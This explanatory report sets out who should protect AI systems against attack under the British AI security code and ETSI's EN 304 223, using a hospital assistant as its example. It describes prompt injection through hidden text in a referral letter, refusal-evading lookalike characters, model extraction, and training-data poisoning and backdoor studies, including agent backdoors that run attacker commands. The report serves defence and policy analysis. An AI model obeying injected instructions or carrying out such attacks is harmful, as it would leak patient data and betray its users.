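# Who must protect AI systems against attack: proposed duties from design to disposal

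## What is attacked, at which stage, and who could be held to protect it

AI security is the protection of AI models, the systems built around them and their data against attack. It is a branch of cybersecurity with the added difficulty that much of what defenders must protect came out of training rather than being written by a programmer. Most AI systems also pass through several parties before anyone uses them. Codes, standards and laws in Britain, the European Union and the United States divide the work of protection among these parties, but they differ in how they divide it and how binding they are.

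A model is the mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. Training sets its weights, which are often billions of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, prompts and permissions that people use with it.

### One assistant, three organisations

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that summarises patient records and drafts discharge letters. The software firm that built it licensed a copy of a language model that another company had trained on a vast amount of web text. The firm then trained the model a little further on clinical notes (a step called fine-tuning), wrote its standing instructions, and connected it to hospitals' records software. The hospital's IT staff installed the product and decided which records and functions it could access.

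Such chains are common. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that different organisations often carry out data collection, training, deployment and application building. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that few developers in medicine have the computing power or data to train a language model from scratch, so most adapt an existing one.

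An attacker looking at the hospital's assistant has a good deal to choose from.

| Target | In the hospital's assistant | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text; the clinical notes for fine-tuning | Model company; software firm |
| Weights | The original model; the adapted version | Model company; software firm |
| Prompts | Standing instructions; clinicians' questions; documents the assistant reads | Software firm; hospital |
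| Software components | Code libraries, add-ons, the browser on the ward | All three, and outside suppliers |
| Connected tools | Record system, e-mail, referrals | Hospital |
| Logs | Past questions, answers and actions, with patient details in them | Software firm; hospital |

### The attacks, from training to deployment

The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), splits a system's life into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Researchers who study attacks mostly distinguish only between interfering with a model during training and exploiting a trained model. Training happens in development, and again in maintenance whenever someone retrains the model. Design also matters because someone decides then what the assistant may access, as does end of life, since a discarded disk can still hold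 weights and patient data.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, give a longer list of attacks than the one below, with 40 techniques and 112 variants, though Cisco sells defences and has some interest in a long list. They also point out that a defence that works in one phase may be useless in another, which is the reason for sorting attacks by stage. For example, checking where training data came from will not stop a hostile e-mail that the system reads two years later.

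Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. It happens during development. In the hospital's case, an attacker could plant material in the web pages that the model company collects or in the clinical notes that the software firm adds. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that leaves the model's behaviour normal until a particular phrase appears in its input. A very small share of bad data can be enough, and Goh and colleagues consider it impractical for experts to screen the whole training set.

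An attacker can also alter the model files themselves instead of the data. This typically happens on a public repository or at a supplier, so the danger is greatest when one organisation passes a model to another. Goh and colleagues warn that an altered model can keep its normal benchmark scores, and that backdoors have survived the usual safety training. The software firm therefore cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model it receives. Adapters, which are small add-on files that developers share and combine, carry the same risk, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which one compromised vendor passes a backdoor to dozens or hundreds of health care institutions.

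Attackers use adversarial inputs against a model after it is deployed. The attacker changes an input slightly, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model makes a mistake. Researchers first showed this with images, and the standard example is a stop sign altered so that a classifier labels it as a speed limit sign. In text, swapping a few Latin letters for Cyrillic lookalikes may get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

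Prompt injection, also a deployment attack, means hiding instructions in text a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. The attacker does not need an account on the system. For example, a referral letter from outside the hospital could contain a line in white type telling the assistant to forward the patient's file. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, allowed a similar attack by e-mail. Images can also carry such instructions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful outputs from image-reading models, obtained without access to the models' inner workings.

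Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 12 simulated patient conversations on three small commercial models, three times each, with and without injected text such as invented clinical guidelines. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with injected text and in 4 of the 108 without it. A follow-up on the leading models of October 2025 tried to get them to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. The follow-up was very small, and those models are now more than a year old. It also favoured the attacker by letting malicious code in the browser rewrite the patient's message before it reached the model. The weak spot was therefore the browser, which neither the model company nor the software firm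 controls.

An attacker can recover training data just by asking the deployed model questions. With the right prompts, a model may repeat passages it memorised, including names and e-mail addresses. A milder attack reveals only whether a certain person's record was in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues note that if the set came from a study of a rare disease, this is enough to reveal the person's diagnosis. For the hospital's assistant, the obvious target is the clinical notes that the software firm used for fine-tuning.

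Distillation is training a new model on another model's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but an attacker can do it without permission to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. This happens during deployment and can look much like heavy ordinary use. In model extraction, a related attack, the attacker uses the model's answers to work out facts about its structure and weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered one layer of commercial language models this way. They write that limiting the number of queries helps, but that a determined attacker with money can get around the limits.

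An intruder or insider can steal a model's weights by copying the files from the computers that hold them. The risk starts in training and lasts until the last copy is erased. The thief can then run the model without the owner's filters or logs, and study its internals to prepare other attacks. In the example, a thief could steal from either the model company or the software firm, because both hold weights. If the model company had published its weights for anyone to download, there would be nothing to steal from it, but it also could not recall the model if a flaw were found.

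### Why a patch is often unavailable

When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer finds the faulty lines, changes them and sends out an update. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with AI, where many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have worked on adversarial images for over a decade with little progress. These weaknesses are hard to fix because a learned behaviour comes from a great many weights acting together, not from particular lines of code. Engineers frequently cannot tell why a model failed on one input and not on a near-identical one.

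That leaves retraining, which is slow and expensive and may change behaviour that was fine before. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, raises the same problem of a data scientist who receives a bug report but has no obvious way to "patch" anything. Of the vendors studied, 82% had no disclosure policy specific to AI.

It is also hard to remove the influence of data from a trained model. If the software firm finds that it trained on a poisoned batch of notes, or on the records of a patient who objects, it can retrain from scratch or from a copy saved before that data was used. Adjusting the existing weights to cancel the data's influence, which researchers call approximate unlearning, takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Attackers have extracted data that a model had supposedly unlearned.

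Prompt injection is the hardest case. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it processes the doctor's request and the sentence hidden in the referral letter in the same way. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to limit what a system can do after a successful attack.

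Ordinary computing also has permanent flaws, so the contrast should not be overstated. Sinha and colleagues give two examples: Spectre, a family of weaknesses in processor chips, and the protocol that routes traffic between internet networks, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits and using several layers of defence. Much of the hospital's assistant, such as its login page and its link to the record system, is also ordinary software that can be patched in the usual way. Still, a duty to "fix known vulnerabilities" cannot mean the same thing for the model as for the login page. Somebody will have to bear some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

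### Who can prevent it, who has the task, who pays

If the hidden line in the referral letter works and a patient's file goes to a stranger, asking who was "responsible" mixes three questions: who was able to prevent it, whose job it was to prevent it, and who compensates the patient or pays the fine. The answers can be three different organisations.

The ability to protect an AI system depends on knowledge and control, which are divided among the organisations in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this division for AI that acts by itself in regulated trades, and the description fits the hospital well. The model company knows its model's failings but not what people will use it for. The software firm shapes the product for the ward, often with less technical skill than the model company. The hospital understands the ward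 but may never hear of the failings. Suppliers keep some risks confidential and are unaware of others, and some risks appear only when the components are combined. A firm also sees little beyond the partners it has contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, calls the "accountability horizon". The hospital has a contract with the software firm but none with the model company. Control can also shift along the chain, because a firm that adapts a model could override its original safety training, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns.

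Whoever assigns the task can give it to a party badly placed to do it. In the checklist for hospitals by Goh and colleagues, developers screen incoming text for injected instructions, a clinical committee decides what the assistant may be used for, and clinicians approve any change to a record. Most of this seems sensible, but the checklist also makes hospital IT staff responsible for testing the model for backdoors, even though Goh and colleagues explain in the same article that tampered models pass the standard tests. A large teaching hospital might manage this or hire someone who can, but a small one would have a duty it lacked the means to carry out. Goh and colleagues call the framework conceptual and say it needs trying out in real hospitals.

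The labels for these parties vary, which causes confusion. In the European standard, the model company and the software firm are both "developers" and the hospital is a "system operator". Reed and colleagues call the software firm a "deployer", but in the EU AI Act "deployer" roughly means the hospital.

A court or a contract can make a party pay for harm even if that party was not careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective software. It proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, and proposes that owning the finished product should not by itself make a buyer responsible for layers it cannot control. Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funds, also object to placing all responsibility on one party. They would keep the organisation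 that uses the AI primarily responsible, but have the rules take account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

The cruder rule is easier on the victim, though. A patient whose file has leaked cannot work out which of three companies let it happen, and each company has reason to blame the others. If one company has to pay first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, the patient avoids that dispute. This works well only if the company that pays can recover anything, which again depends on contracts.

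### How firmly a duty binds

Two documents may ask for the same precaution but have very different consequences for a firm that ignores them. The weakest kind of document is guidance, which only advises. NIST's catalogue of attacks, for example, describes its guidance as voluntary and without the force of law. A voluntary code is slightly stronger because an organisation can publicly agree to follow it. Breaking that promise may embarrass the organisation or lose it customers, but the code itself carries no penalty.

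A technical standard comes from a recognised standards body and uses wording that an auditor can check. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct citation. Even a "shall" binds only those who choose to follow the standard or are otherwise obliged to. In the EU, once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the law that the standard supports. A company may comply with the law in another way, but must then show that its way is good enough.

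A contract can turn any of these into an obligation. If the hospital writes a standard into its purchase terms, the software firm must meet it or be liable for the breach. The model company signed nothing with the hospital, so it is bound only if its licence agreement with the software firm includes the same terms. A small software firm may have little power to insist on that with a large supplier.

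Statute binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or court can usually enforce it. But an engineer may sometimes find a voluntary guide more useful. A law may require an "appropriate" level of security, backed by a heavy fine, without specifying what to do about the referral letter, while a voluntary guide may describe the precaution in detail.

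## The British code and the European standard EN 304 223: duties for developers, operators and data custodians

The European standard EN 304 223 sorts organisations, such as those behind the hospital's assistant, into roles and gives each role its own security duties. Most of its text comes from a voluntary British government code of January 2025, which grew out of guidance from 2023. The standard reached its present form in December 2025.

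### From guidelines to standard

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work on the original guidelines, published in November 2023. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The guidelines refer to only two parties, a "provider" and a "user", and the NCSC wrote them mainly for providers. The provider looks after the data and designs, deploys and maintains the system (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). A commentator in Professional Security noted that this also made providers responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain. ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* lists four stages in the guidelines, ending with operation and maintenance, so retiring a system had no stage of its own.

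In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned the guidelines into a draft code with 12 principles and asked for comments. The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* based its case for the code partly on a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected particular security features from AI companies, 39% said no and a third did not know. The survey covered only seven sectors, so it does not describe British business as a whole, but it suggests that many customers were unlikely to demand much security from their suppliers.

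The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that the department received 123 responses. Of those who answered the question, 80% backed the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. Support for the proposed roles was lower, at 62%, and only 45% thought the duties were detailed enough to improve security, against 32% who did not. The government called that 45% a majority, although it is less than half.

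The department changed the draft in response to respondents' comments. It renamed the "data controller" role "data custodian" because the original term already has a different meaning in data protection law. It also added a thirteenth principle, on end of life. It changed several duties from "should" to "shall", including keeping logs, applying controls to known risks, giving end-users guidance on a system's proper use and limitations, and publishing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file that let a recipient check that nobody has altered it. It changed the duty to be able to restore a system to a known good state from "shall" to "should".

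The rewriting also moved work from developers to operators. Under the draft, developers had to warn both operators and end-users about threats they could not resolve, and had to tell end-users how the system might use their data. In the final code, operators inform end-users, and developers supply operators with the information. The duty to justify the choice of a poorly documented model also moved to operators. There is a practical case for this, since a model company may not know who the end-users are. But these changes conflict with the department's general policy, "secure by design", which it says places responsibility on those who develop the technology.

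Some duties became lighter. The draft would have required developers and data controllers to validate that public training data did not compromise their security. Now developers have to document where the data came from, which helps them trace poisoned data but does not keep it out. The draft also recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. That recommendation disappeared after respondents complained that the testing rules were too prescriptive. No agreed international framework for red teaming existed at the time.

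The final version of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) went to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. In April 2025 ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" under the 13 main principles. The European standard, EN 304 223, followed on 8 December 2025.

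The wording of the duties barely changed between the British code and the European standard, but the definitions did. In the British code, a system operator is whoever embeds or deploys an AI system in its infrastructure, or does so for others under contract. In its April specification, ETSI added whoever handles the system's "ongoing maintenance". It also linked the roles to the EU AI Act, under which a developer can be a "provider" and an operator can be a "deployer", or also a provider if it changes the system. The December standard kept both additions. The specification listed some twenty outside documents, including NIST's and Google's frameworks, as necessary for applying it, but the standard lists them as useful reading that isn't required for conformance.

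The December text mainly gained status. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations voted to approve it. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Its new status alone does not make it a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

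### The thirteen principles

The table gives the main duties under each principle in ETSI's standard. "Both" means developers and system operators.

| Stage | Principle | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness | All organisations: AI security in staff training, fitted to each job | Spread updates through several channels |
| Design | 2. Secure design | Both: assess risks before building; restrict permissions; vet outside components and providers. Custodian: check that the use suits the data's sensitivity | Both: ensure that outside providers follow the standard |
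| Design | 3. Threats and risks | Both: analyse threats. Operator: apply controls, with cost among the considerations | Both: cover poisoning and privacy attacks; keep reviewing the system |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Both: where human oversight is a safeguard, build technical measures for it | Both: make oversight possible. Developer: make outputs easy to assess |
| Development | 5. Assets | Both and custodian: keep an inventory; check and clean data. Operator: plan for recovery from AI attacks | Operator: be able to restore a known good state |
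| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Developer: separate development environments; controls on outside access. Both: a policy for reporting flaws; incident and recovery plans | Both: cloud contracts that support these duties |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | Operator: justify any poorly documented model in writing. Both: re-run evaluations on released models | None |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Developer: audit trail; origin of public training data; hashes | Developer: pass on the documentation; log changes to prompts |
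| Development | 9. Testing | Developer: test before release. Operator: test before deployment | Both: use independent testers. Developer: share findings |
| Deployment | 10. End-users | Operator: explain data use, limitations and likely failures. Developer: supply the information | Both: help end-users and affected people in an incident |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | Developer: patches where possible, other plans where not. Operator: deliver patches | Developer: re-test after major updates |
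| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Operator: log system and user actions | Operator: analyse the logs. Both: watch for changes in performance |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | Both: involve custodians; dispose of data and models securely | None |

The duty on permissions would protect the hospital most. Developers and operators have to give the assistant only the access to other systems that its function requires, and assess the risk of that access. David C of the NCSC gave much the same advice about prompt injection, and here it is a requirement. An assistant without a way to send e-mail outside the hospital cannot forward a patient's file to a stranger, even if the referral letter contains an instruction to do so.

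Another requirement in the same group is too strong. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, yet under the next principle ETSI warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk despite the controls. An auditor who took the requirement literally would have to fail every language model that reads text from outside. A more workable reading is that designers must plan for such attacks and limit the damage, but an auditor and a supplier could easily disagree about whether the designers had done enough.

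Data custodians share the work of listing, protecting and cleaning data. The only requirement that falls on them alone is to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data behind it and the controls that protect that data. They can also specify security controls, though developers "should", but need not, verify that these are in place. A custodian has to be included in discussions about what data the system needs only if the custodian is inside the developer's organisation. The British department narrowed this duty because the draft wording implied that developers would have to consult third parties.

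A hospital judging a product would want the supplier's documentation and test results. The software firm must keep an audit trail and test the product before release, but sharing the documents and findings with the hospital is only a recommendation. The firm must supply whatever the hospital needs for its guidance to clinicians, but it could meet every requirement without ever showing the hospital a test report. The department chose "should" for sharing documentation because of "potential complexities" that some developers might face, but did not elaborate.

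Operators must log what the system and its users do so that investigators can later work out what happened, but analysing the logs for signs of attack is only recommended. An operator can therefore comply without reading its logs, and may not learn of a leak until someone who received the data reports it.

### When the developer cannot fix a flaw

Developers have to provide security patches "where possible", and system operators pass them on to end-users. As the hospital example showed, there is often no patch for the model itself. In that case the developer still needs plans to reduce the risk. It also has to tell the operator about any threat it cannot resolve, so that the operator can work out what the threat means for its own system. The operator then has to tell the end-users.

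For example, the software firm would warn the hospital about prompt injection, in which text in an incoming document may change what the assistant does. The hospital might then remove the assistant's access to e-mail, or require a clinician to approve each change to a record. It would also warn the clinicians, who could then be suspicious of a strange summary of an outside letter.

ETSI's standard requires the warning ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that it describe the risk in detail, along with its possible effects and the recommended response. A line in the release notes saying that language models may be vulnerable to manipulation might therefore comply, though it would be nearly useless to a hospital's IT department. The standard also sets no deadline for the warning.

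The chain is also designed for one developer and one operator. The hospital's assistant has two developers, and the rule doesn't cover warnings from one developer to another. Taken literally, the rule requires the model company to warn the hospital, even though the company has no contract with the hospital and may never have heard of it. In practice the company would tell the software firm, if anyone, and rely on the firm to pass the warning on. It would help if the licence between the two companies required the model company to warn the software firm.

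End-users, the employees or consumers who use the system, are the last to be warned. In the hospital, these are the clinicians. Nobody has to warn the patients, even though their records are at risk.

### Disposal

The UK government's code and the European standard have the same two rules for the end of a system's life. When a developer or operator decommissions a model or system, it must involve the data custodians and securely delete the "applicable data and configuration details". When it transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model, it must also involve the custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". The transfer rule is meant to stop security problems from moving from one AI system to another.

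Involving the custodian makes sense, because the custodian is most likely to know which permissions applied to the data and where the copies are. But it is hard to see how a company can share ownership of a model and also dispose of it, unless the rule on sharing ownership refers to leftover copies that nobody should keep. The decommissioning rule does not list the weights among the things to delete, although fine-tuned weights may contain traces of patient records and the principle's title refers to disposing of models. Neither rule sets a deadline or requires proof of deletion.

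The two rules also do not cover well the case where the model company stops supporting its model while the hospital is still using it. The hospital has not decommissioned anything, so its disposal duty has not begun. The developer's duty to have contingency plans for when it cannot provide updates might apply. But the standard does not require notice before support ends or a minimum period of support, so a hospital would need to negotiate both.

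### The hospital's assistant under the standard

The model company and the software firm are both developers, because the company created the model and the firm adapted one. The hospital is a system operator because it deployed the assistant in its own infrastructure. All three are probably data custodians too: the hospital for its patient records, the firm for the clinical notes it used in fine-tuning, and the model company for its web text. ETSI expects such overlaps and allows one organisation to hold several roles.

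Before signing, the hospital has to write down what problem it wants the assistant to solve and what security risks the assistant brings. It also has to investigate the software firm, and should make sure the firm follows the standard. The hospital and the firm together decide the assistant's permissions. The assistant needs to read the patient's record and save a draft letter, but not to search other patients' files.

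The software firm can check the hash of the model it receives against the one the model company published. A match means nobody altered the file on the way, but the check cannot detect a backdoor that was already there when the company computed the hash. The firm also has to re-run evaluations on the model. It does the fine-tuning in a separate environment, and because the clinical notes are not public, they must stay inside the training and development environments.

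Before the assistant goes live, the hospital has to test it with the firm's support. A small hospital may have nobody who can carry out this duty, a problem already seen in Goh and colleagues' checklist. The standard recommends independent testers, who would help, but somebody has to pay them. The hospital then tells its clinicians where their questions go, who may read them, and how the assistant tends to fail.

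When the referral letter with the hidden instruction arrives, the assistant may produce a bad summary, but it cannot send the file anywhere if its permissions are set correctly. The attempt appears in the log, and IT staff may notice it if the hospital analyses its logs as recommended. If the file does leak, the hospital follows the incident plan it had to write and test beforehand.

The patient's position is less clear. The standard has a category called "affected entities" for people who may not use a system themselves. The department created it partly for consumers affected by AI systems. But the definition in the British code and both ETSI texts covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, and a patient whose discharge letter the assistant drafted is directly affected. This looks like a drafting mistake repeated in all three documents.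 Even if the patient does count, the duty to help affected people after an incident is only a recommendation ("should").

Suppose next that the hospital pays the software firm to maintain the assistant after installation. Under ETSI's wider definition, the firm is now a system operator as well as a developer. It must test the product before release as a developer and before deployment as an operator, and it must keep logs and deliver its own patches. The developer's warning about an unfixable flaw goes from one department of the firm to another. The hospital also remains an operator because the assistant still runs in its infrastructure. The standard has no rule for dividing duties between two operators, so unless the contract divides them, each can assume that the other is keeping the logs.

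A hospital can be both developer and operator. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British department commissioned to accompany its code, describes a hospital that builds its own chatbot on an outside company's model to give general health advice and schedule appointments. According to the guide, which provisions apply to an organisation depends on whether it trains its own model, fine-tunes someone else's, or only sends questions to a model that another company runs.

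### Who escapes, and who gets off lightly

The draft of the UK government's code excluded companies that sell or offer models and components without developing or deploying them. The final version describes them as "not likely" to be in scope. They fall instead under separate codes for software and for the governance of cyber security. ETSI dropped the table containing this exclusion but added no role for sellers, so a company that only resells AI still has no obvious place in the scheme. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, it promised a baseline for the whole supply chain, "from vendors to integrators and operators", but the standard covers vendors only if they also have another role, such as developer or operator.

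The omission matters because attackers can tamper with a model on its way from one organisation to another. On a plain reading, a website that hosts other people's model files offers models without developing them. Nobody would expect it to retrain a faulty model, but it is well placed to scan uploads, display hashes and remove files found to contain a backdoor. The scheme doesn't require it to do any of this, so the operator who downloads a file has to assess it, usually with less information than the host has.

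One sentence deals specifically with model weights. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where the weights could be confidential. The department improved on the draft by adding this after the consultation, and more general duties to secure assets and control access to models also apply to operators. But the standard does not specify which thieves a developer should expect to stop, or distinguish a small classifier from a model that cost a great deal to train and could help its thief attack others, so the developers of these two models could both write "proportionate" in an audit report and mean entirely different things.

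Distillation gets slightly more coverage. A developer that lets outside customers query its model must apply controls against attacks made through that access, and ETSI gives query rate limits as an example. As with weights, the developer decides how strict the controls need to be.

The code and both ETSI texts describe some developers' duties as "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, and refer readers to the accompanying guides for details. A programmer who publishes weights for anyone to download does not know who the operators are, so cannot warn them individually or make them install an update. Much of the burden therefore passes to the operator. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risks, add its own controls, and share the paperwork with end-users. A bank can do this, but a small charity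 that chose a free model because it had no money probably cannot.

But open-source developers should still have some duties. They can publish a hash, state where the training data came from and list known flaws without contacting the people who download the model. These tasks are as easy for an open project as for a company, and arguably more valuable, because the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it later.

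Even those clearly in scope have some discretion. Operators choose their controls partly by cost and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This is normal in corporate security, where the company that takes the risk usually also bears the loss. In a hospital, much of the loss falls on patients, who have no say in how much risk the board accepts.

### Checking compliance, and evidence of use

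A requirement marked "shall" is of limited use to buyers who cannot check whether it has been met. Sotiropoulos deliberately left verification out of the British guide because standards bodies have a separate process for writing conformity tests. ETSI's test is TS 104 216, which the December 2025 standard already cites as the guidance on evaluating systems. The following month, however, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development. The trade body also expected the British government to update its code to match the European text.

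In January 2026, ETSI released TS 104 008, a method for checking AI systems continuously, because retraining and updates can make a single audit out of date (ETSI, 2026). The method covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, so it is not a specific test of the 13 principles. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports a companion baseline, TS 104 033, for the computers that train and run models.

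Without a common test, a supplier can claim to follow EN 304 223, and a buyer must either trust the claim or devise its own test. Two auditors may also reach different verdicts on the same product, particularly where the standard uses words like "proportionate" or "appropriate".

Evidence of use is scarce. The catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) shows that Slovenia published the standard nationally in January 2026, within about a month of its adoption, but this doesn't show that any Slovenian company changed its practices. techUK wrote that the British department was "now looking to raise awareness" of the standard and broaden its use, which suggests a campaign was just beginning. Neither techUK nor ETSI said how many companies follow it. In 2024 the UK government promised to monitor uptake of its code and whether it worked. Repeating the survey of 350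 businesses would be a reasonable start, since the results could be compared with the earlier finding that 47% had no AI-specific practices.

### The argument for keeping it voluntary

Some respondents to the UK government's call for views wanted the requirements to be compulsory at once. The government had already argued in the call that it needed to understand the evidence better before regulating, and that international consensus should come first. The department replied that its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard had support, and that it would keep working on that consensus. It also wanted a code that could change with the technology. It chose ETSI for the global standard because industry has a large part in ETSI's work, the process is usually fast, and the standards are free. In January 2025 the government still planned separate binding rules for the handful of companies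 developing the most powerful models.

Cost was another concern. Of the 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected financial or other effects from following the code, though very few supplied figures. In its response| the government argued that a successful attack would cost more than good security, and that companies could stand out from competitors by complying. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, similarly argued in a 2025 talk| that security standards help innovation.

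The competitive argument depends on customers who ask about security and can tell good security from bad. The department's survey found few signs of such customers. The claim that an attack costs more than protection may be true for society as a whole but not for the company paying for the protection, especially if the damage falls on someone else's patients. Cadzow oversold the result when he said in the ETSI announcement that organisations could now have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design, since his committee's own standard warns of the risk that remains.

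Internet-connected consumer devices provide a better argument for starting with a voluntary code. Britain published one for them in 2018 and later built compulsory security requirements on it, which the UK government describes as the first of their kind in the world. A voluntary code lets companies find out which duties are workable before a regulator fines anyone for breaking them. Several duties in the AI code need that trial, including the duty to "withstand" attacks and the rule on disposing of a model while sharing it. Meanwhile, a hospital can copy the useful provisions into a contract.

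The department also considered a form on which AI companies would tell customers what they had done to secure a product. It dropped the idea because the form would burden companies and might expose them to liability, and because it expected the code to improve security more. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants might have found such a form more useful than several of the code's 13 principles.

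## Poisoned training data and tampered model files: duties along the supply chain

ETSI's standard requires the model company behind the hospital's assistant to record where its public training data came from, but not to show that the data is clean. Experiments since 2023 suggest why a company would hesitate to promise that. A few planted documents can be enough to poison a model, and an attacker can get them into a training set without breaking into anyone's computers.

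### How poison gets in, and how much is enough

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer who uses one downloads the images separately. Domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed one controls what later visitors download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They found a different weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia on a known schedule. A malicious edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy, even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, if nobody blocked the accounts responsible.

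The team did not edit Wikipedia and knew of no real case of anyone poisoning a web-scale dataset. But criminals had already bought lapsed domains to spread malware through software libraries that other websites still loaded.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They trained bigger models on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter.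 They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. This backdoor is about as harmless as a backdoor can be, and the team chose it because they could measure it without further training.

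A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor any model, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, success depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This matters to the hospital's software firm because developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

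The 250 figure may not hold for other attacks or for commercial models. It comes from backdoors that made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach, and the largest model tested was small compared with today's commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also did not give their pretrained models the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. When they continued training one model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its language to German slowly weakened.

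### Two follow-ups that point in different directions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful backdoor survives later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor, designed to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, survived all the clean training. In the most successful version, the trigger was the kind of ordinary-looking file path that a user's request might contain. Given 32 attempts at each request, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and the smallest model for 13.1%.

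However, that attack took roughly half a million documents. When the team cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run. So 250 documents is not a reliable estimate of how many it takes to hijack an agent.

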